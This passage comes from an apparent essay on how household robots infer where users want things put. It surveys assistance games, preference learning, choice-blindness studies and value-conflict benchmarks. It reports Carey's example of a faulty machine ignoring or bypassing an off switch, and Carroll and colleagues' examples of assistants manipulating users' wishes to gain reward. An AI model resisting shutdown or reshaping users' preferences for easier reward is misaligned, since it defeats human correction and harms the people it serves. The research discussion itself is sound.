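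A machine can also be unsure about the wrong things. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that supposedly serves human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It isn't sure what that color is, so it has a reason to ask, but the answer won't stop it from making paperclips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give one reason to keep an off switch even on a machine that knows its user's preferences exactly, because the user may know something else that the machine doesn't. For example, a robot may be right that its user wants the jars in the pantry, but only she knows that the shelf is about to collapse.

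In the game, though, the owner's "yes" matters only as evidence that throwing out the cracked teapot is good for her. A robot that is already certain of this has no reason to ask, even though the teapot belongs to her. Designers could add a penalty for acting without permission, but the robot would then ask to avoid the penalty, not because it was unsure. The argument from uncertainty explains why a robot should ask about goals that only the user knows, but it does not by itself explain why the robot should ask about decisions that only the user is entitled to make.

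### Machines that start out wrong

Being unsure of the goal doesn't protect anyone if the machine is wrong about what its uncertainty means. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can make the off-switch result fail. In its example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and both values of θ are equally likely. A safe action is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error, so it values the risky action at 54 when θ is 1.

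The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because its expected gain is either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. It starts with the correct probabilities for θ and is still unsure of its value, but this uncertainty doesn't affect its choice because both values of θ favor the risky action.

In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. She never gains more than 2 in the other cases, so she loses on average whatever she does. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. This strategy earns 1 from the nine good machines in ten and 0 from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. However, if the faulty machine can bypass the point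 at which she could stop it, it will, and she again loses on average.

Carey also describes a machine that can't tell two actions apart. It watches a person choose the better action many times, records each choice under a label that covers both actions, and then does the worse one. Its predictions look perfect, so testing them won't reveal the fault. The robot that couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones could have made the same error. After watching someone put a hundred clean mugs in the cupboard, it could have learned that mugs go there.

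A robot can also infer the wrong goal when it is mistaken about what a person is able to do. Suppose someone with a sore shoulder leaves the cereal on the counter because the pantry shelf is too high. A robot that assumes she can reach the shelf will infer that she likes having cereal on the counter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all models of human behavior used to infer goals are sensitive to errors about what actions do, or about how much people care about the future. The result concerns guarantees of learning exactly the right goal. According to the paper, small errors will presumably lead to similar behavior.

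Carey's objection holds even if the data could reveal the goal, because a machine with a faulty model can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. Designers can have the machine consider more possibilities, including that its reward function is wrong. But Carey points out that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

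Carey instead recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously, that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong, and that the machine would have no incentive to remove. Carey thinks the assistance-game framework could feasibly describe such a system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies even less on uncertainty. It proves that an agent maximizing a single reward can't be guaranteed to meet all five requirements for accepting correction in a standard set, in settings where, for instance, it could rewrite its own reward. The paper proposes several separate objectives, with the safety objectives ranked strictly above the task.

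Giving safety top priority can make a machine stop when told to, but it doesn't supply the missing goal. A user who stops the robot in front of the cupboard still has to tell it that they meant the pantry.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build general-purpose assistants now address the problem in their published rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, released in October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new rules are based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

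OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people intend, but not the only one. A new part of its rules explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. A kitchen robot would use both the instruction "put the crackers away" and what the family said about crackers last week.

OpenAI's rules also limit what a model may do with its guesses about what a user wants. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. Unlike the robot's reason to defer in the off-switch game, this rule doesn't depend on how sure the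 model is, so a robot that followed it would ask about the teapot even if it were certain of the answer. OpenAI also requires models to support correction and shutdown, so they aren't meant to decide each time whether deferring is worthwhile.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. Under the constitution, Claude is supposed to attend to both the specific outcome someone wants from a request and the deeper aim behind it. Anthropic's summary of the document says that Claude should treat users like "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The company also acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

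## The view that data can stand in for asking

The user of STARS had to approve a goal for every object in the kitchen, and would have had to answer another question for each new object. Most researchers who build tidying robots have tried to avoid asking users so often.

Proponents of this view argue that people leave plenty of evidence of what they want. By the time a robot arrives, a family has put away hundreds of things, seldom at random. If the robot can learn the pattern, it can work out where the cereal goes without interrupting anyone.

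### Common sense from other homes

A robot can learn where things usually go by studying other tidy homes, which requires nothing from the user. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot this way in houses whose designers had put everything in a sensible place. When the robot enters a new room, it maps the room and judges whether each object is out of place. If it finds a remote control on the floor, it compares the object and the room with its record of the training houses, predicts what kind of furniture remote controls belong on, and looks for that furniture.

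Sarch and colleagues then asked five human judges which of two placements of the same object was more plausible. The judges preferred TIDEE's choice to the most common place for that kind of object only 54.3% of the time, so a simple list of usual places would have done nearly as well. They preferred it to the designers' own placement 34% of the time, where a perfect system would have scored 50%.

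None of the judges lived in these rooms. Their votes show that TIDEE's placements were reasonable, in Kirk and colleagues' sense, but not that any resident wanted them. TIDEE did give residents a way to object. When Sarch and colleagues briefly retrained it on a sentence describing an alarm clock on a desk as out of place, its estimated probability that such a clock was misplaced rose from about 10% to between 62% and 76% in three test rooms.

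*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) studied how much people agree about where things belong, using data from 372 people. For each combination of object and room, ten people sorted the furniture into places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it ends up in an untidy one, and places where nobody would find it. The researchers kept the eight answers that agreed best and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which conventionally means roughly 0.2 to 0.6. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicine and packaged food such as cereal.

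Housekeep counts a place as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it. A simulated robot with direct access to their answers therefore placed every object correctly, but on average only about 65% of the annotators agreed with each placement. The other 35% might still have accepted a place they didn't choose. The annotators were also judging pictures of furniture in a generic room, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much real households differ. But it suggests that for things like cereal, common sense can rule out the bathtub without determining which cupboard to use.

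### Other people's shelves

Online shops recommend products by comparing a customer's purchases with those of other customers, a method called collaborative filtering. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) applied this method to arranging objects on shelves, because they considered it "highly impractical" for a robot to keep asking people how to do each task. Their program records whether a person keeps two objects on the same shelf (1) or on different shelves (0). It then uses patterns in earlier users' answers to predict the answers a new user hasn't given.

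Here is an invented example with four earlier users:

| Same shelf? | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | New user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and tomato sauce | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pasta and rice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cereal and honey | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |

The earlier users split evenly over whether to keep cereal with honey, so their average of 0.5 doesn't help predict what the new user wants. But the new user keeps pasta with the sauce and away from the rice, as Ana and Ben do. Both of them keep cereal with honey, so the new user may want that too.

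Abdo and colleagues turn this into a formula. The predicted rating is the overall average, plus adjustments for pairs and people whose ratings tend to be high or low, plus the product of a number *s* for the pair and a number *t* for the person. In the example, the average is 0.5 and the adjustments are zero. The ratings fit if *s* is 0.5 for pasta and sauce, −0.5 for pasta and rice, and 0.5 for cereal and honey, with *t* equal to 1 for Ana and Ben and −1 for Carla and Dev. The new user's two known answers require *t* = 1, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The prediction for cereal and honey is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so if the honey is in the pantry, the cereal should go there too.

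The program finds the values of *s* and *t* that best fit the known ratings, usually with three numbers for each pair and each person instead of one. Nobody has to tell it that some people group foods they eat together and others group foods that are alike. In the real data, it gave the pair of pasta and tomato sauce similar numbers to the pair of cereal and honey.

The data came from 1,284 people, who said online whether they would put various pairs of groceries on the same shelf ("no", "maybe" or "yes"). Once the program had twelve of a person's answers, it predicted 65% of the others exactly, compared with 50% for a method that used the average of everyone's answers. Preferences can conflict, as when someone wants pasta next to both rice and sauce but doesn't want rice next to sauce, so the program groups the objects to satisfy as many of the predicted preferences as it can.

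Abdo and colleagues also tried this on a real robot. They arranged 15 groceries the way one of their survey participants had, and gave the robot two more to put away. Over 25 runs with different participants' arrangements, it chose the right shelf 82% of the time.

Fifteen volunteers tried the same kind of puzzle, finishing the arrangement of a stranger's shelves. They put 7% of the items on the wrong shelf when two were left to place, about a quarter when four of the 17 were left, and 33% when ten were left. The program got 41% wrong with ten left. The shelves apparently held more information than the program could use, so better software might reduce the need for questions. But even volunteers who could see where most of someone's groceries went couldn't always tell where the rest belonged.

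### What the home already shows

The robot in that experiment looked at the shelves instead of asking its user, and treated two items on the same shelf as a "yes". Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) generalize this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that people have already shaped the place they live in to suit themselves, so its current state is evidence of what they want, including things they would never think to mention.

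In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot can predict that it will break the vase, but it hasn't been instructed to avoid this. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice cares about the vase, and that the vase had a 90% chance of still being whole if she cares and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Seeing the vase whole raises the probability that she cares to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if the vase stands in a corner where Alice never goes, it would probably have survived whether or not she cared. If both chances are 90%, the probability that she cares stays at 50%. Shah and colleagues found this weakness in their own method. When the vase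 was far from Alice's usual route but on the robot's, the robot broke it.

Their algorithm considers different things Alice might want, simulates how she would have behaved in each case, and looks for the wishes that make the present state of the room most likely. The inference depends on how much effort that state required. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account, that apples don't get into a basket by themselves, so a basket of apples near a tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked. But a vase gets dusty whatever its owner wants, so a dusty vase doesn't suggest that she likes dust. By the same reasoning, five boxes of cereal in the pantry are good evidence about where the sixth should go, because somebody chose to put them there.

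A robot could also protect the vase by avoiding all unnecessary changes, but it would avoid some changes people want. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops unless someone replaces its battery. Alice had kept it running, but the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. The robots that avoided change let the train stop, while the robot that inferred Alice's wishes from the room replaced the battery.

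These tests used tiny simulated grids, and the robot knew beforehand how everything worked and which features of the room might matter. A real robot would have to learn both. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, explains that the effort may be worthwhile because other ways of learning what people want need a lot of expensive human feedback, even for simple tasks.

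A tidying robot faces a further difficulty, because someone who asks it to tidy a room presumably doesn't like the room as it is. A cereal box on the counter may be there because the family wants it there or because someone was late for work. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room, whose state gives the robot no reason to think that Alice values cleanliness, even though she has just told it to clean. Their algorithm adds the inferred wishes to the stated ones, with a weight to balance them. They write that the robot would ideally notice the conflict and ask Alice what to do.

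The state of a home is therefore better evidence of what a robot should leave alone than of what it should change. If a couple moved in this morning and their shelves are still empty, the state of their home is no evidence of what they want.

### A few examples from the user

If the shelves are empty, the user can still give the robot a few examples. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that needs only a handful to clear a floor. Suppose the user types in that a yellow shirt and white socks belong in the drawer, and that a black shirt and a dark purple shirt belong in the closet. A language model summarizes these four placements as a rule that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes go in the closet. It then applies the rule to things the user never mentioned, assigning black socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer.

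The rule also makes object recognition easier. The language model takes the categories from the rule and passes them to an image classifier, which only has to tell light clothes from dark ones, not identify a particular shirt. The robot drives to the nearest object, photographs it, classifies it, looks up where that category goes, and places or tosses the object there. It repeats this until it finds nothing more on the floor.

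Wu and colleagues tested the language part of the system on 96 written scenarios set in bedrooms, living rooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put objects, with two examples for each place. The language model, a version of GPT-3, then has to place as many new objects as there were examples.

| What the language model had to go on | New objects in the right place |
|---|---|
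| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Random guessing would have scored about 30%, so common sense helped a little. When given the examples without a summary, the model sometimes generalized from them incorrectly. For instance, it put black socks in the drawer with the white socks, although this user sorted clothes by color.

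Most of the improvement came from what the user had told the system. Adding the examples raised the score by 33 points, and summarizing them added another 13. The summary required no further effort from the user, so a better language model can get more out of the same few words, but someone first has to say where their shirts go. Even a method that used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to put each new object with the most similar example scored 83.7%, far above GPT-3's score using common sense alone.

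Summaries can also lose information. When Wu and colleagues tested the system on objects the user had already placed, it placed only 91.8% of them correctly, because it was working from its summary and no longer had the examples. A robot could avoid these mistakes by checking the user's original list first. The most common fault was a summary that just listed the examples again, which gave the model no general rule to apply to new objects. Older versions of GPT-3 did this more often, and one scored only 75.7% on new objects.

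Wu and colleagues ran eight scenarios three times each on the real robot, with ten objects on the floor each time. The robot put away 85% of the 240 objects correctly. It did not find some objects, misidentified others and dropped or mishandled a few. The language model picked the right place for every object the robot had found and correctly identified. In these small tests, the robot had more trouble seeing and grasping objects than working out what the user wanted.

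### Where TidyBot's preferences came from

Wu and colleagues wrote the 96 scenarios themselves and describe no survey of real households. They deliberately included different ways of sorting, such as by material, by season, or with shirts kept apart from other clothes. The 45.6% for common sense is low partly because of this variety, so it doesn't show what share of objects a robot without examples would put away correctly in real homes.

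The 91.2% has the opposite problem, because nearly every scenario follows a rule that fits in one sentence. That is why a summary written by a person is enough to place 97.5% of the new objects correctly. Real kitchens have exceptions. Someone may keep all the mugs in the cupboard except the one that holds the pens, and two examples per shelf are unlikely to include that mug.

Wu and colleagues checked their answers with 40 people from their own institutions. They showed them the examples and two ways of placing the new objects, one from TidyBot and one from CLIP, and asked which fitted the examples better. People picked the one closer to the official answers 82% of the time, or 95% if ties count as agreement. This shows that the official answers follow sensibly from the examples, but not that anyone puts things away like that at home.

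### Newer systems and the user's part

TidyBot's language model is several generations old, and *RoboTidy* (2025), a newer test for tidying robots, criticizes the system for limited robustness across environments. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* traces the work that followed collaborative filtering. Some systems learned a person's tidying style from demonstrations. More recent ones show pictures of a room to a model that handles both images and text, or combine a home's past arrangements with its present one. Others ask the user when the demonstrations are ambiguous. The paper tries to explain people's arrangements by whether a place is practical, is convenient out of habit, keeps related things together, and fits common sense.

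*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* describes APOLLO, a 2026 system that combines several of these ideas. A small model learns where a particular user puts things, and a language model helps when the small one is unsure. APOLLO also learns when not to place an object, because the user may not want it in that room. Earlier systems weren't designed for this. They also struggled when a partly arranged room contained mistakes, which is a serious weakness in a method that treats the present arrangement as evidence.

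Other recent work assumes that the robot has personal data and focuses on how it uses or collects them. In one *RobotAgentBench* task, the robot packs a bag for Emma, and its household memory already records that she needs her wallet and power bank when she works away from home. Hu and colleagues have people teach the robot about their belongings, though they also describe methods that predict how someone will use an object from the object's history and the person's recent actions.

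None of this work shows that general data is enough. Wu and colleagues built TidyBot because people differ, and like Kirk and colleagues, they reject the idea that one plan suits every home. But they deny that the user has to state each goal. TidyBot's user never said where the black socks go, and the owner of five boxes in the pantry never mentioned cereal, but the robot had good evidence of what each wanted. The information still came from the user, who had supplied it earlier, in connection with something else, or without meaning to.

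This is a good answer to the claim that only the user knows the goal, at least for people whose habits are regular and whose homes are already in order. It is a weaker answer for decisions that only the user is entitled to make, such as whether to throw out a cracked teapot. Abdo and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which people had strong feelings about robots organizing their personal items, which suggested that the robot should ask where those items go.

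## Objections to relying on the user's word

Asking the owner of a cracked teapot whether to throw it out makes sense if she has an answer and her answer settles the matter. Psychologists have found many situations in which people form an answer only when asked. Some AI researchers argue that even a clear answer shouldn't always decide what a machine does.

### Preferences made on the spot

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews nearly three decades of experiments in which people's preferences changed with how researchers asked about them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, rather than reporting one they already had.

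Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where they offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, both bets paid nine chips on average, or $2.25, but one was much safer than the other.

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | −24 chips (1 chance in 12) | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | −5 chips (10 chances in 12) | 9 chips |

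People first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet then put a higher price on the long shot. A robot fetching the bet these people preferred would have brought the safe one if it had asked them to choose, and the long shot if it had asked for prices.

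Slovic explains that naming a price in money draws attention to the amounts in the bet, whereas people choosing between bets look more at the odds. In a later experiment, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the bets offered prizes such as a dinner for two rather than cash.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted even when they offered special incentives and had economists run the sessions. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. A family faces no penalty for being inconsistent about cereal, though it gets some feedback every morning when it reaches for the box.

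Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. A family that has kept its cereal in the pantry for ten years doesn't need to construct a preference when a robot asks where the cereal goes. A couple with empty shelves might, and so might someone sorting through a dead parent's belongings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 book with the same title as Slovic's paper, add that people who construct a preference use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. A robot's question is one of those cues.

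### The switched photographs

People may also accept a choice they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. Three times per session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

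Participants spotted only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. Most participants explained why they had picked a face they had rejected, with as much detail and confidence as when they explained their real choices. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the switched photograph, such as the woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde.

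Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the trick with 40 people and then had them choose from the same pairs again without any switches. Participants stuck with their original choice 93.3% of the time for pairs that hadn't been switched, but only 56.6% of the time for pairs that had. When they hadn't noticed the switch, the figure was 43.8%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than the one they had first preferred.

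*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) disputes that people are blind to these switches. The researchers ran a computer version with 64 people and switched eight of thirty pictures. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to point out the switched pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 switches they had not mentioned at the time (65.5%). Their pupils had also widened at switches they didn't mention. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others that the switches were part of the experiment.

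The 65.5% combines results from two kinds of pictures. Participants later identified 83% of the unmentioned switches with color photographs of varied scenes, but only 29% with black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment. Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses. So the original 13% probably understates how often people notice a switch, but the size of the understatement depends on what they are choosing between.

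Under either explanation, a user's silence is weak evidence that the robot got it right. A user who finds the crackers in the wrong cupboard and says nothing may not have noticed, may think she misspoke, or may not care enough to complain. Her silence is especially weak evidence if she had no firm preference to begin with, since Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to mention a switch when they had been unsure of their choice.

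### What a robot records after asking

A robot's question may create the preference it is meant to discover. Suppose a couple who moved in this morning don't care where their cereal goes. The robot asks whether it should go in the cupboard, and they say yes. They might also have said yes to the pantry, and the robot would have recorded either answer as a confirmed preference. STARS obtained its goals through yes-or-no questions of this kind, but its researchers had fixed the right answers beforehand, so their experiments couldn't show whether a proposal would sway a real user.

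The wording of the question could also change the answer. If the robot asks where the cereal would be handiest, the couple may think about breakfast and want it on the counter. If it asks what to clear off the counter, they may think about clutter and want the cereal put away. They would then be giving different answers about the same box, as in the casino result. Reading out a list of places could have a similar effect if the couple agree to the first acceptable one.

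Asking again later doesn't fully solve the problem. If the couple give the same answer a week later, they may be repeating a preference they already had, or they may have grown used to finding the cereal where the robot put it. The second round of choices in the 2013 experiment shows how this can happen. A better check is to ask in two different ways before anything goes on the shelf. The robot could also record whether the user named a place unprompted or only agreed to one, and be more willing to revise a place the user only agreed to.

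No one ran these experiments with household robots, and choosing a shelf differs from choosing a bet or a face. The experiments show that a person's answer can depend on how the question is asked, but they don't show how often this happens when a robot asks about a kitchen.

### Wishes that are easy to satisfy

A badly worded question changes someone's answer by accident, but training can also give a machine an incentive to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her and supports her routine unhealthy eating.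 Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

In another of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them has a positive total from the third theory onwards, so its best plan is to convert him.

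A tidying robot could face a milder version of this incentive. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time when putting jars on a low shelf but only 70% of the time on a high one. If its score depends on whether the jars end up where the user says she wants them, it can raise the score by learning to reach better or by persuading her that low shelves are nicer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in assistants that follow instructions. If an assistant gets more reward under some instructions than others, it has an incentive to steer the user towards the ones that are easier to carry out.

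Scoring the machine by what the person wanted at the beginning can lock in wishes that the person would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would encourage that thinking, even if he was going to question it later. Scoring by initial wishes doesn't always prevent influence either, because someone who gets what he asked for may come to dislike it. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet and who would hate the life once he had it.

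Making the AI plan less far ahead prevents some slow manipulation, but it doesn't stop clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and reduces the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose wishes can change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. Their most careful definition allows a plan only if every version of the person the AI could bring about would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only plan this definition allows is doing nothing.

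Assistance games avoid this difficulty by assuming that the person's goal never changes. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped develop these games, are among Carroll's coauthors. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count when someone changes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building an assistant that has preferences about how to carry out each instruction but none about which instructions it gets. If the user asked for the jars to go on the high shelf, such a robot would try to put them there as well as it could, and it would have no reason to talk the user into choosing the low one. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

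### When choosing creates the wish

These objections undermine the idea that a user already knows the right goal and only has to report it, but they don't show that data could replace her. If the couple in the empty kitchen form a preference only when they choose, no record made before then can contain it, which strengthens the claim that the user has to take part.

Forecasting the couple's answer, however accurately, doesn't get around this problem if the answer depends on what the robot proposes. Suppose they would agree to the cupboard if the robot proposed the cupboard, and to the pantry if it proposed the pantry. A predictor could forecast both answers correctly, and the robot still wouldn't know where to put the cereal. If it acted on one forecast, it would be making the couple's decision for them. Similarly, a robot could know in advance that a gambler in Las Vegas will choose the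 safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and still not know which one to bring her.

The user's role is then to decide, and a robot that asks her inevitably helps her do so. Slovic quotes an earlier paper on environmental surveys, which argues that survey designers should work as "architects" of a defensible answer rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. Slovic also describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct them, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. A robot putting away a cereal box could do this by naming both places and what each is good for. Saying "the cupboard is easier to reach, but the pantry has more room" leaves more of the decision to the couple than asking "shall I put it in the cupboard?"

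A robot could also ask for reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that without knowing these, a machine can't know how a preference extends to new cases. If a father says that the cereal goes on a low shelf so that the children can reach it, the robot also learns something about where the children's cups should go. But in the photograph experiments, people fluently gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to such doubts that a reason can justify an action even if it didn't cause it. The father may have picked the shelf at random, but if he stands by his explanation, it is still a sensible basis for placing the cups.

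They accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. People can usually say how much quality matters to them compared with cost, and a system that learns this does little harm if its scope is limited. Putting the groceries away seems just as narrow. Their criticism applies more to a general assistant that helps the same person for years as their preferences change.

### Other people's claims

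A user may not be entitled to have her wish carried out, even if it is firm and stable. She may tell the robot to throw away her flatmate's teapot, read out a guest's letters, or keep the bleach where a toddler can reach it. Her wishes are clear in these cases, so asking her again won't help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and not simply the preferences of whoever is using it. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Their first main reason is that a person's preferences can change, conflict or fail to cover a situation, in which case they don't determine what the machine should do. The second is that preferences can be unacceptable. A good human housekeeper would put the cereal wherever the family liked but would refuse to throw away a lodger's post.

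Another way to take other people into account is to add up everyone's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the simple form of this approach. The teapot example shows one reason why. If three flatmates would each be slightly happier with the shelf clear, their combined preference might outweigh the owner's wish to keep her teapot. Most people would say the three have no say because the teapot isn't theirs, a judgment that follows from a rule about property but not from a total of everyone's satisfaction.

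Somebody still has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them. In a flat shared by four people, that means asking all four instead of one, and their answers may depend on the wording of the question just as much as a single user's would. Role-based standards therefore still require consulting people, but mostly earlier, to settle general rules before anyone asks about a particular teapot.

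### Household conflicts in RobotValues

In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how models that could plan a robot's actions handle such conflicts. Their dataset, RobotValues, contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible actions. Each scene has a picture from the robot's viewpoint, a description of its task, and a set of actions that each put a different value first. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water before someone slips, or it can attend to the woman.

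Language models wrote the scenes from details about real respondents to a survey covering 64 countries. For each action, the models then wrote a reaction from the point of view of everyone it would affect, and used those reactions to identify which value the action put first. Another model generated the pictures. After automatic checks and about 30 hours of checking pictures by hand, a little over half of the original 16,000 scenes remained. Han and colleagues sorted the values under ten household norms, which include safety, privacy, efficiency, honesty and following the owner's commands.

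Ten models that roboticists use, all of which handle both images and text, responded to the scenes. When they could choose freely, they tended to favor safety and accommodating people's behavior, and they gave less weight to privacy. No household chose these priorities, so a family that cares a great deal about privacy would get a robot with different priorities unless the family could change them.

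Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the two conflicted. Picking at random would have scored about 20%. The models often failed even when they could correctly identify which value an action served. Extra training on the dataset raised one small model's score on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, so the weakness isn't permanent.

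Most of these models are small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. The people in the scenes are invented, so the dataset can't show what real housemates would think of a robot's choice. But the models were told explicitly what to prioritize and often acted against it. Asking the user a good question therefore isn't enough by itself, because a robot that then falls back on its default has wasted the user's time.

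### Goals that norms leave open

Sometimes a norm fully determines the goal. If a household has a toddler and the only cabinet that locks is in the bathroom, the robot can be fairly sure that the medicine belongs there and needn't ask. More often, norms rule out a few options and leave several. For safety, the bleach shouldn't go on the low shelf, but it can go on any of the high ones. The robot shouldn't throw out the flatmate's cereal, because it belongs to her, but she could reasonably want it in the cupboard or the pantry.

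In those cases the robot still has to find out what somebody wants, though the norm may change whom it should ask. For a shared shelf, the robot may need the agreement of everyone who uses it.

In another RobotValues scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make room for a shelving unit. It has been told to put boxes and loose items into bins for donation or disposal, and it returns with an empty bin to find the owner absorbed in a box of mementos. A decent standard for household robots would forbid taking the box out of her hands, but the robot couldn't learn from it which of the photographs she wants to keep. She may not know that herself until she has looked through them.

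## Whether better models or more data close the gap

Most things a robot has to put away are easier to place than a box of mementos. The family has an agreed place for its cereal, for example, and a wrong guess does little harm. As language models improve and robots draw on more records, a robot might one day guess where such things go well enough that it rarely has to ask. How close it can get depends partly on the robot and partly on how much households differ.

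### The limit on guessing

The same limit applies to cereal as to canned beans. If 60% of the households that look alike to the robot keep cereal in the cupboard and 40% in the pantry, its best rule is to pick the cupboard every time, which is right in 60% of homes. If it instead picked the cupboard 60% of the time and the pantry 40%, it would be right in only 52% of homes (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

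To state the limit in general, let G be the goal this household wants, and let X be the context, meaning the instruction and whatever the robot can see without learning anything about this particular family. In a given context x, the best possible accuracy is the largest probability of any goal:

best accuracy in context x = max over g of P(G = g | X = x)

A robot that names the goal g is right with probability P(G = g | X = x), so its best choice is the g with the highest probability.

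The robot can raise the limit by observing more of the kitchen. Suppose half of these kitchens have a shallow pantry and half have a deep one. With a shallow pantry, 90% of families keep their cereal in the cupboard, and with a deep one only 30% do. The overall split is still 60 to 40, but a robot that looks at the depth of the pantry can be right in 80% of homes. It does this using information about the room and other people's kitchens, without learning anything about the family's habits.

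Now let U be information about the user. A standard identity from information theory separates what this information can contribute from what it can't:

H(G|X) = I(G;U|X) + H(G|X,U)

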